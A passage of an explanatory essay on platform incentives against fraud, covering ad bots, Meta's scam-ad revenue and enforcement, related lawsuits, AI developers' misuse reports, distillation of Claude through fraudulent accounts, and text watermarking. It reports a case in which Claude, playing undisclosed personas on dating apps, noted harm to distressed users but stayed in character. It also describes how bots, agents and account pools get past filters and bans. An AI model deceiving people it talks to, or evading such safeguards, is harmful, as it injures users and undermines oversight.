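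If DoubleVerify's records are right, it detected the bots in those 43 cases, but only after they had been served ads. Whether advertisers lost money then depends on whether they were billed for those ads. Adalytics says that some clients' invoices suggested they had paid for such views. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* quotes a bot-detection specialist who thought that the technology had failed. In another article, AdExchanger said it was unclear whether advertisers had paid for the ads, but buyers pointed out that they pay for the filtering either way. Adalytics, like DoubleVerify, has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sells services to advertisers and competes with some of the companies it criticises.

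The Media Rating Council replied that its standards don't require companies to block bots before showing an ad, and in several places discourage it because blocking reveals how the filter works. Its audits cover the lists of suspected bots that DoubleVerify and HUMAN supply, but not billing arrangements or whether the ad-buying software uses the lists. The council had never accredited Integral Ad Science's bot avoidance or the tool behind the 17% figure.

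The industry's other main check leaves a similar gap. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, a trade body, maintains a list of data-centre addresses known for bot traffic and certifies companies that fight fraud. DoubleVerify has been certified every year since the scheme began. It says the group lets companies remove bots before or after an ad appears, as long as they filter everything an advertiser might pay for.

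Adalytics' findings show that a company can pass an audit while its customers' ads still go to obvious bots, because the audit doesn't cover the decision to show the ad or the invoice. They therefore don't prove that the audits were careless. Wilbur and Zhu wanted an auditor that could tell whether a search engine filtered some advertisers' clicks less carefully than others'. To do that, an auditor would have to send its own test bots, including disguised ones, through the whole system and check which visits appeared on the bill. The council has said it will add some of Adalytics' observations to its testing, which is a step toward that.

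### How much of the traffic is fake

Estimates of invalid traffic differ by a factor of ten or more, and most come from companies that sell protection against it. PPC Land reports that in mid-2026 DoubleVerify put fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic at 0.6% in North America, while Integral Ad Science put invalid traffic at just over 1% worldwide. Earlier that year, Lunio, which sells protection against fake clicks, estimated that 17.6% of clicks on LinkedIn ads were invalid.

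The low figures count views, mostly in campaigns that already use the companies' filters, while the high one counts clicks. A low figure helps a company show that its filter works, and a high one helps it attract new customers. None of the figures can include fraud that the company failed to detect.

It is hard to say whether detection is keeping up with fake clicks. Advertisers aren't leaving, and George Mason University cites a forecast that online ad spending would grow by nearly 8% a year and pass $678 billion in 2025. But their continued spending is weaker evidence that the problem is under control than players staying in poker, chess or esports. Those players have usually seen some cheating and decided to put up with it, whereas advertisers who can't see how many of their clicks are fake haven't made that choice.

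### AI agents that shop for people

AI agents now browse websites on behalf of real customers. Someone might ask an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon for less than $150 a night, and the agent might click on an ad and book a room. A filter that looks for bots should reject that click because it came from software, even though it led to a booking from a real customer.

Scott McDonald of the Advertising Research Foundation told an industry meeting in September 2026 that companies need to tell good bots from bad ones because "some of them are likely to be your customers", according to MediaPost's *A2A Marketing Gains Traction, Albeit Conceptually* (2026). Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify argues that the industry needs new language because "invalid traffic" no longer covers everything non-human visitors do. DoubleVerify sells services that sort this traffic, so it would gain from a more complicated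 definition, but the hotel booking supports his argument.

An agent's visit can be valid for one advertiser and invalid for another, depending on what each wants. A hotel that pays for clicks can value an agent's clicks by how often they lead to bookings. If an agent opens 20 ads to compare prices and books one room, each click is worth much less than a click from a person who opens three and books one. A soft-drink company that pays for views wants people to remember its brand, so it probably gets nothing when an agent loads the page.

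Agents are still a small part of web traffic, but they are hard to distinguish from people. HUMAN Security said that agents made up about 2% of the traffic it observed and that about half of all the traffic was automated, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that agents that imitate human browsing routinely get past ordinary filters, and describes a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. If half of all visits come from people, a filter that wrongly flagged 7% of them would flag nearly two human visits for every agent visit, even if it caught every agent.

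Ad networks and websites both earn more if agents are counted as valid visitors. Fraudsters can exploit this by making their bots look like shopping agents. AI programs that openly identify themselves while collecting web pages are simpler to handle, since existing practice counts their visits as general invalid traffic. The Media Rating Council plans to publish the first of its draft standards on AI in early 2027 and more by the middle of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). The planned topics include invalid traffic and ads inside chatbots.

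Advertisers could avoid much of the problem by paying for sales instead of clicks, because a hotel has no reason to care whether a person or an agent made a genuine booking. Wilbur and Zhu also saw this as a possible answer to click fraud, but noted that advertisers would then have reason to hide sales from the network. Google tested the idea in 2007 and required participating advertisers to track their sales with its software. Paying for results also works less well when the result costs the user nothing, since bots can install an app or fill in a form almost as easily as click an ad.

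## Scam advertisers on social media

Advertisers cheated by fake clicks can respond by spending less. Social network users cheated by scam ads can't do this because they pay the network nothing, while the fraudsters pay it to run the ads.

The best evidence of how a platform treats scam advertisers comes from internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters reported on them in November and December 2025, in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the first batch gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

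### How AI helps scammers

AI makes a famous person's endorsement easy to fake. In 2024 a flood of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, some with AI-generated celebrity endorsements, alarmed Japanese regulators. The Consumer Federation of America's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, from a lawsuit against Meta, describes an American ad for a fake government programme. The ad used an AI video and reached more than a million people, even though the advertiser had disclosed that the video contained altered or invented footage. Honest advertisers use such footage too, so the disclosure didn't prove fraud, but together with an offer of government money it was a good reason to look more closely.

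Scammers also use AI to get past identity checks. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired in 2024 to study its Chinese ad business, found that fraudulent advertisers used AI to generate false documents in case Meta asked who they were.

Meta's AI can make a scam ad more persuasive. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz used test ads to ask people if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ feature offered him ten alternatives. One included the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although Horwitz hadn't mentioned a system. He declined the suggestions, and his original ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people. Dozens replied, and he told them he was a reporter.

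### What scam ads are worth to Meta

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, including medical products. Scams alone would account for less. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. Meta estimated in another document that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

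Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, the ads with the highest legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. Like the ad platform in the earlier example, Meta could profit from scammers as long as it bore only a small part of the harm. Meta's leaders had decided, according to the same document, to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

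According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action in the first half of that year that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge, however, told colleagues to be cautious because they had "specific revenue guardrails."

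If the $135 million limit on lost revenue was binding, it was tight. It equalled about 1.5% of what Meta expected to earn from banned ads, and legitimate ads blocked by mistake counted towards it. But another advertiser usually buys the space left by a removed ad, so if Meta counted only its net loss, the team could have removed more than $135 million of ads.

Meta classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem, but in 2022 it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers.

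### When Meta bans and when it charges more

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates the probability of fraud at 95% or more. That threshold is rational only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs 19 times as much as missing a fraudster. If an honest advertiser is worth $1,000 to Meta, the threshold implies that a missed fraudster costs only about $53. That is plausible if Meta counts only its own losses, but not if it also counts the victims' losses.

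If the software accurately gives each of 100 advertisers a 90% probability of fraud, then 90 are fraudsters, ten are honest, and Meta keeps all 100 as customers.

Big spenders got even more leeway. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Meta loses more revenue when it blocks a big advertiser, which raises its threshold for doing so. Four fraudulent campaigns that it removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. But a big fraudster also reaches more victims, which would lower the threshold if Meta had to pay for the harm.

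Since 2024, Meta has charged more to advertisers it suspects of fraud but doesn't ban, a policy it calls "penalty bids". Meta runs an automated auction for each chance to show someone an ad. According to the Consumer Federation of America, the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, how likely the user is to respond, and the quality of the ad. Under the policy, a suspected fraudster has to pay more than an honest advertiser would to win the same auction.

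A simplified, invented example shows the effect. In each of six auctions, two honest advertisers bid $10 and $7 for 1,000 views, and a different fraudster bids against them. Five of the fraudsters bid $15, and the sixth, who has a more lucrative scam, bids $25. The winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. Under the penalty, a fraudster's bid counts for half its value.

| Policy | Scam ads shown | Honest ads shown | Meta's revenue |
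|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 6 | 0 | $60.00 |
| Penalty | 1 | 5 | $57.50 |
| Ban | 0 | 6 | $42.00 |

The penalty removes five of the six scam ads at little cost to Meta, because the remaining fraudster now pays $20 instead of $10. This fits Stone's statement that Meta's tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive.

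The Consumer Federation complains that Meta makes more money from riskier advertisers. In the example, Meta does earn more from the scam ad that still runs, but not more in total. A better objection is that the penalty keeps out the weakest fraudsters and lets in the one who can afford it, probably because he takes the most from his victims. A ban would stop him too, but Meta would earn $15.50 less than with the penalty.

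Meta used the penalty on Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, after finding that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta said it later cut ties with the company. Reuters looked for the company's registered headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

### What happened when Meta cracked down in China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from these companies in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from scams and other banned ads.

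Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller ones, so Meta often doesn't know who the advertiser is. It also gives the large agencies special protection. When its software flags one of their ads, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days. Horwitz bought access to such accounts for $30 or less each, after telling the sellers he wanted to run banned ads.

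In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. In the second half of the year, banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

The fall and the rise together are better evidence than either alone, since a coincidence would have to explain both. But besides the change to the team, Meta also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies, and half of the advertising from those it then approved broke its rules. Stone said Meta restored the freeze in late 2024. The figures are also Meta's own estimates. Even so, halving the share within six months suggests that Meta could have stopped far more of these ads than it usually did.

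The improvement cost Meta up to $1.8 billion a year (ten percentage points of $18 billion), or about 1% of its total revenue. The net loss would have been smaller because other advertisers would have bought some of the space.

One document linked the decision to pause the team's work to "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. In February 2025 managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of other countries' ads. Stone said they did so to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

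That would be a good reason if the team's staff could prevent more harm elsewhere, but employees also gave revenue as a reason for holding back. In May 2025 they found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under the agencies' special protection. When someone asked if Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

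### Checking who the advertiser is

Opening an ordinary advertising account on Meta takes little more than an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth, so a banned fraudster can return almost immediately. Advertiser verification makes a new account harder to get because the advertiser must pass an identity check before its ads run.

Meta has required identity documents for American political ads since 2018. It estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. That is $7.9 billion a year at 2024 revenue, so losing advertisers would probably cost Meta much more than checking them. Some of those lost would be honest businesses that didn't bother with the paperwork. Meta also sells a verification badge and support package for up to $349.99 a month, and managers feared that fewer companies would buy it if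 every advertiser had to pass a check.

Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Stone said that advertisers Meta considers verified brought in 70% of its revenue by late 2025, up from the 55% given in the documents for 2024. An internal Meta review concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. The review didn't explain the difference, so verification may not be the main cause. But Google's advertising revenue, like Meta's, comes from advertisers rather than the people who see the ads, so a platform can earn money this way and still verify advertisers.

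Meta considered adopting universal verification voluntarily and planned to announce it in 2025, then cancelled the announcement. According to the documents, it would accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and said verification was "not a silver bullet".

Taiwan and Singapore require advertiser verification. Taiwan started with financial advertisers in 2023 and extended the rule to all advertisers in 2024, when its regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. At that rate, the fines for 1,900 ads would equal the $342 million a year that Meta earned from rule-breaking ads in Taiwan. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta complied. It paid only about $590,000 in fines in 2025, for four violations, so the threat had more effect than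 the fines themselves.

Reports of how well advertiser verification worked seem to conflict. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% where it was required. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%.

Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. Meta tested the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general. The ministry counted two kinds of scam over about a year, during which Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system and set up a portal where citizens could report fraud. If those two kinds made up 30% of all scam ads and fell by 95%, while the rest stayed the same, the total would fall by about 29%.

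Identity checks alone might also achieve a reduction of roughly that size. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If this means twice as much per dollar spent, and unverified advertisers made up 45% of spending, as they did across Meta in 2024, replacing all of them with verified advertisers would cut problematic ads by 31%. The remaining problematic ads would come from verified advertisers, which supports Stone's point that verification needs to be combined with other measures.

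Some of the scam ads also moved abroad. An advertiser on Meta can choose several countries at once. If it budgets $100 for four countries and Meta blocks its ads in one, Meta's software can spend the whole $100 in the other three. In that case, people worldwide still see about as many of its ads as before.

Meta found in experiments that ads blocked in Taiwan were being shown in other countries instead. One document noted that the revenue had moved to the remaining countries and that "This would go for harm as well". Meta therefore recovered much of the money it would have lost. National rules can protect a country's own residents, but the reduction in scams there overstates the reduction worldwide. Staff warned that other governments might respond with their own rules, and that Meta would only move scams elsewhere unless it enforced verification globally.

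### Lawsuits in the United States

Section 230 gives platforms immunity for users' content, but not if they helped create the part that is illegal. Because of Meta's AI tools, scam victims could argue that Meta had helped create the illegal parts of scam ads.

On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, in California, ruled on two lawsuits over Facebook and Instagram ads that promoted Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the two cases. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI to generate false text and images, and Seeborg let the case go ahead. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose faces appeared in fake endorsements alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred that claim, because the scammers alone had decided what the ads would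 say.

Seeborg relied partly on Horwitz's experiment, since Meta's software, not the reporter, had produced the "paycheck to paycheck" text. He also reasoned that because Meta's review system had passed "facially ridiculous" ads, a jury could find that Meta knew about the fraud. Meta replied that the review was automated, but Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and so couldn't plead ignorance.

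A legal blog post, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), objects that the court's reasoning penalises Meta for reviewing ads automatically rather than not at all. If courts applied that reasoning broadly, platforms might have less reason to screen ads. Judge Seeborg limited it to absurd ads, such as one offering free tips that would earn 30% to 40% a day.

Seeborg dismissed the investors' case, *Bouck*, on 11 June. Meta had argued that if it had helped to write the ads, the case was really about false statements that led people to buy shares, and a 1998 federal law bars many such suits under state law. Another judge ruled the same way in two similar cases in July. This obstacle applies only to investment fraud, so a victim of a fake medicine ad might still be able to use the March ruling, but would have to show that Meta's AI contributed to the deception.

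*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Suddeth* tried again and that Meta again relied on Section 230. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a judge hearing a suit by two impersonated financial professionals called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling".

Other plaintiffs have focused on Meta's own statements and conduct. The Consumer Federation sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026, alleging that Meta misled users about how hard it fought scams. Meta again invoked Section 230, and the Federation was contesting that defence in court in July, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Santa Clara County, California, filed a similar suit in May.

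Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scams. The state alleges that Meta profited from scam ads and helped create some of them. It wants Meta to pay penalties, compensate consumers and give up its profits from the ads. Giving up the profits would remove much of Meta's reason to keep the fraudsters as customers. The state also wants the court to appoint a monitor, who could check Meta's policing without relying on the company's own figures.

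Meta's new contract terms for advertisers took effect on 30 October. Adweek reads them as making advertisers "solely responsible" for anything Meta's AI creates or changes in their ads, even if Meta switched the feature on, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo cautions that PPC Land couldn't check the quoted passages. The clause could make honest businesses pay for Meta's mistakes, but it does little to recover money from fraudsters, because many will have disappeared before anyone tries to collect.

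### Pressure from Europe

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU. The Commission said Meta had not properly assessed known scam tactics, such as using AI to impersonate public figures, or done enough to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk.

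If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum would be $9.9 billion, roughly ten times the largest penalty Meta had planned for. But the fine could be much smaller, and Meta would pay it only once, while the scam ads bring in money every year.

Platforms would find it harder to treat a duty to compensate victims as an occasional expense, because the amount they owed would grow with victims' losses. Meta estimated that possible rules in Britain and the EU making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. A British regulator had found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023.

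The Commission also suggested that Meta verify its advertisers. Doing so across all 27 EU countries would protect far more people than Taiwan's rule does and leave fewer countries where the blocked ads could move. Fraudsters could still target people in the United States and elsewhere.

### Whether scam ads are declining

Meta rejects the Commission's findings. Stone replied that Meta took down over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and caught 92% of them before users complained (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). Those figures exclude the scam ads Meta didn't find, so they can't show what share of all scam ads it catches.

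The Consumer Federation makes a similar mistake in the other direction when it says Meta removes less than 1% of scam ads. It compares the number of ads removed with the number of times users see a high-risk scam ad, which Meta estimates at 15 billion a day. One ad can appear thousands of times, so removing it may prevent thousands of views.

Stone has also cited a fall of more than 50% in user reports of scam ads. This is better evidence, since a report means somebody saw the ad. But people may stop reporting if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the valid reports users made about fraudsters messaging them.

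Meta has made its Ad Library, a public database of its ads, less reliable for outsiders checking for scams. After learning which keywords Japanese regulators used, staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. They aimed to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later used the method in other countries. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because the ads were removed from Meta's platforms as well as the library. The deletions did protect some users, but they also made the searches a poor guide to how many scam ads remained. Meta would find it much harder to remove scams in advance from a random sample of the ads people see.

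The most useful measure of Meta's progress would be one from its own plans, the share of its revenue that comes from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. Meta aimed to cut that share from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no published figure showing whether it had met the first target or was about to meet the second. The Commission found that the risk of scam ads had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, which casts doubt on a steep decline, at least in Europe.

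Even if Meta met the 6% target, its revenue from banned ads might not fall much. Its advertising revenue grew by 26% in the quarter it reported in October 2026, according to Rijo. If its total revenue grew by 25% a year for two years, banned ads could fall from 10.1% to 6% of that total while the revenue from them fell by only 7%.

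## AI developers and their own customers

Scammers who advertise on social media can use an AI model to write the ads and talk to the victims. The companies that develop these models and sell access to them are platforms too, since they set rules for customers and can ban them. Like Meta, they may earn money from customers who harm other people.

Customers reach a model through an app such as ChatGPT, or through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to the model. App users usually pay by the month, and API customers pay by the amount of text.

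An AI developer has less reason than Meta to keep a scammer as a customer. In an ad auction, scammers bid for victims' attention, so the platform collects part of what they steal. A developer normally charges every customer the same price. If a scam takes $100,000 from its victims and uses $500 worth of AI-written messages, banning the scammer costs the developer at most $500 in revenue. But finding him could easily cost more than $500, and ignoring him costs nothing unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes the developer bear some of the $100,000.

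### What a developer can do

Developers' usage rules forbid fraud, hacking and other abuses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways the company enforces such rules for its Claude models. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to be reselling access or operating from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones. Google lists classifiers, bans and protections inside the model among its defences for Gemini.

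One such protection is training a model to refuse certain requests. In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model is less capable of doing harm.

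Most of these controls work best when a request is dangerous in itself. Unlike a chess site, which sees the whole game, an AI developer sees only the request and has to guess what the customer will do with the answer.

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play invented people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person, and users paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few conversations, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

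Biology is hard to screen because the same knowledge can produce a medicine or a poison. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims such as new painkillers. Its biology classifier allowed most of this work by design, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked legitimate medical research. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

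### What the companies report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse they have stopped. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It also banned others whose activity it knew less about. Its September 2026 report adds cases up to August, including one in which suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

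OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In 2026 it described a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, and a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. Google (2026) reported in February that private companies had frequently tried to copy its models. It later identified what it believed was the first AI-developed attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and may have stopped the attacker from using it widely.

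Readers can't learn from these reports how common misuse is. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse." Suppose a developer with 10 million customers bans 800 of them for hacking. It has caught 80% of the hackers if one customer in 10,000 is a hacker, but only 8% if one in 1,000 is.

The reports also leave out how many honest customers the companies banned by mistake. Chess.com at least publishes how many appeals it receives and grants. Anthropic publishes separate reports on enforcement and complaints because EU law requires them, but they cover only certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service, and not the API, which the dating apps used.

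Evidence about the cases that developers miss is limited and indirect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating the Cambodian group after a lead from WhatsApp, so its own screening may have missed the group. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

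Developers could estimate how common misuse is by checking a random sample of conversations, though this would mean reading honest customers' messages. Outside testers could avoid this by running test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse.

### When the developer is the victim

Developers have the clearest reason to stop misuse that harms their own business. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic says that Chinese companies secretly did it with Claude, using fraudulent accounts. It gives these figures for five of them:

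| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its attributions without its account records.

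At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. That is far more than a person would type, although an honest company's software could send as many. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

An account that sends six requests a day doesn't stand out, so the developer has to link many accounts to detect the activity, just as a chess site must link the accounts of a cheat who keeps opening new ones. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to a single organisation. But after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

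Anthropic has also changed its products to make copying harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training another model, and new classifiers are built to detect attempts to copy it. Anthropic has a strong financial reason to prevent copying. If each of Alibaba's exchanges had earned it 5 cents, the total would have been about $7.5 million, which is little compensation for helping a rival that could take its customers for years.

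Anthropic argues that copying endangers outsiders too, because the copy can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. That is plausible, especially as Anthropic says Zhipu wanted hacking skills. But a developer would fight copying even if it endangered nobody else, so these efforts are poor evidence of how hard the developer works to protect outsiders.

### When outsiders bear the harm

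Fraud and hacking are a better test, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic banned the dating-app studio even though it was a paying customer and its victims had no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic also gave details to other AI companies, Apple and Google, and published the awkward finding that Claude had stayed in character with distressed users. Anthropic's Fable model has stronger safeguards against hacking, which probably also turn away some honest security researchers who would have paid to use it.

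Other evidence fits the developer's own interest more closely. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve, not for the research itself. That rule may have been easier to enforce, but a similar project in a permitted country might have continued. Anthropic also says that Zhipu's employees gave up on Fable and switched to another American company's model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model Anthropic was still selling, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

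Most of these bans probably cost the developers little. Meta was less strict when the suspected fraudster was a big advertiser, and a comparable test for an AI company would be whether it bans a customer who spends millions. The misuse reports don't include how much the banned customers paid. The companies also chose what to publish in those reports, whereas the evidence about Meta came from internal documents that reporters obtained.

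### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and distillation. None involves students' essays, fabricated papers or cheating software for games, which mainly harm other platforms. A developer often can't tell whether such a request breaks anyone's rules, because a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a museum. The school or journal that sets the rule is usually not the developer's customer, so the developer gains little by enforcing it.

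But a developer can help other platforms recognise its model's text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains one method. A model often has several suitable choices for the next word and picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern it produces.

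In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermarking tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT but hadn't released it. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% effective. Willison (2024) notes that OpenAI had working prototypes for a couple of years before the report. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The Journal also reported a survey of ChatGPT users suggesting that a watermark would drive some of them away.

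The surveys are consistent because the public would benefit from detection, while some of OpenAI's customers would lose by it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 users who pay $20 a month, and 100 of them pass off its text as their own. If a watermark leads all 100 to switch to a rival that doesn't mark its text, the developer loses $2,000 a month, while the benefit goes to teachers and editors, who pay the developer nothing.

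OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It confirmed that the method was highly accurate and survived light paraphrasing, but said that people could easily defeat it by changing the whole text. It also said that even a low false-positive rate would produce many errors across a large volume of text. At a rate of 0.1%, for example, checking 10 million human-written essays would wrongly flag 10,000.

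These drawbacks are real, but schools and journals were already using text detectors with similar problems. Careful cheats can remove a mark, but it still catches people who don't take that care, as the hidden instructions in the ICML papers did.

OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who aren't native English speakers. This differs from the problem of detectors mistaking a non-native writer's own style for AI. Apart from chance errors, a watermark flags only text that a model helped to write, so its fairness depends mostly on whether the school or journal allows such help.

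### What EU law changed

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required generative AI providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic said that future Claude models would watermark their text. It is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

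On 5 October OpenAI followed with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes the plan. OpenAI would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for users in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere could switch the watermark on. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text would stay unmarked by default.

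Marking text costs each developer less when the law requires all of them to do it. If the 100 users in the example can't find a suitable rival that leaves its text unmarked, perhaps only 20 leave, and the developer loses $400 a month instead of $2,000. OpenAI's decision to mark text only where the law requires it fits this explanation. OpenAI says it wants to learn from a limited launch, which is also reasonable given how the watermark performed in its tests.

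With a false-positive target of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of passages twice as long. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%. The 99.9% figure in the 2024 report may have described a different method or much longer texts, so it is a poor guide to the tool OpenAI released.

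Other platforms can't yet use the watermark to police their users. Because of the risk of errors, OpenAI gives its detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves, so most teachers and editors can't use it. Anthropic plans to offer a detection service. Detectors such as Pangram already recognise most undisguised AI text without a secret key, but a watermark would still be useful as a second piece of evidence because it doesn't depend on the writer's style.

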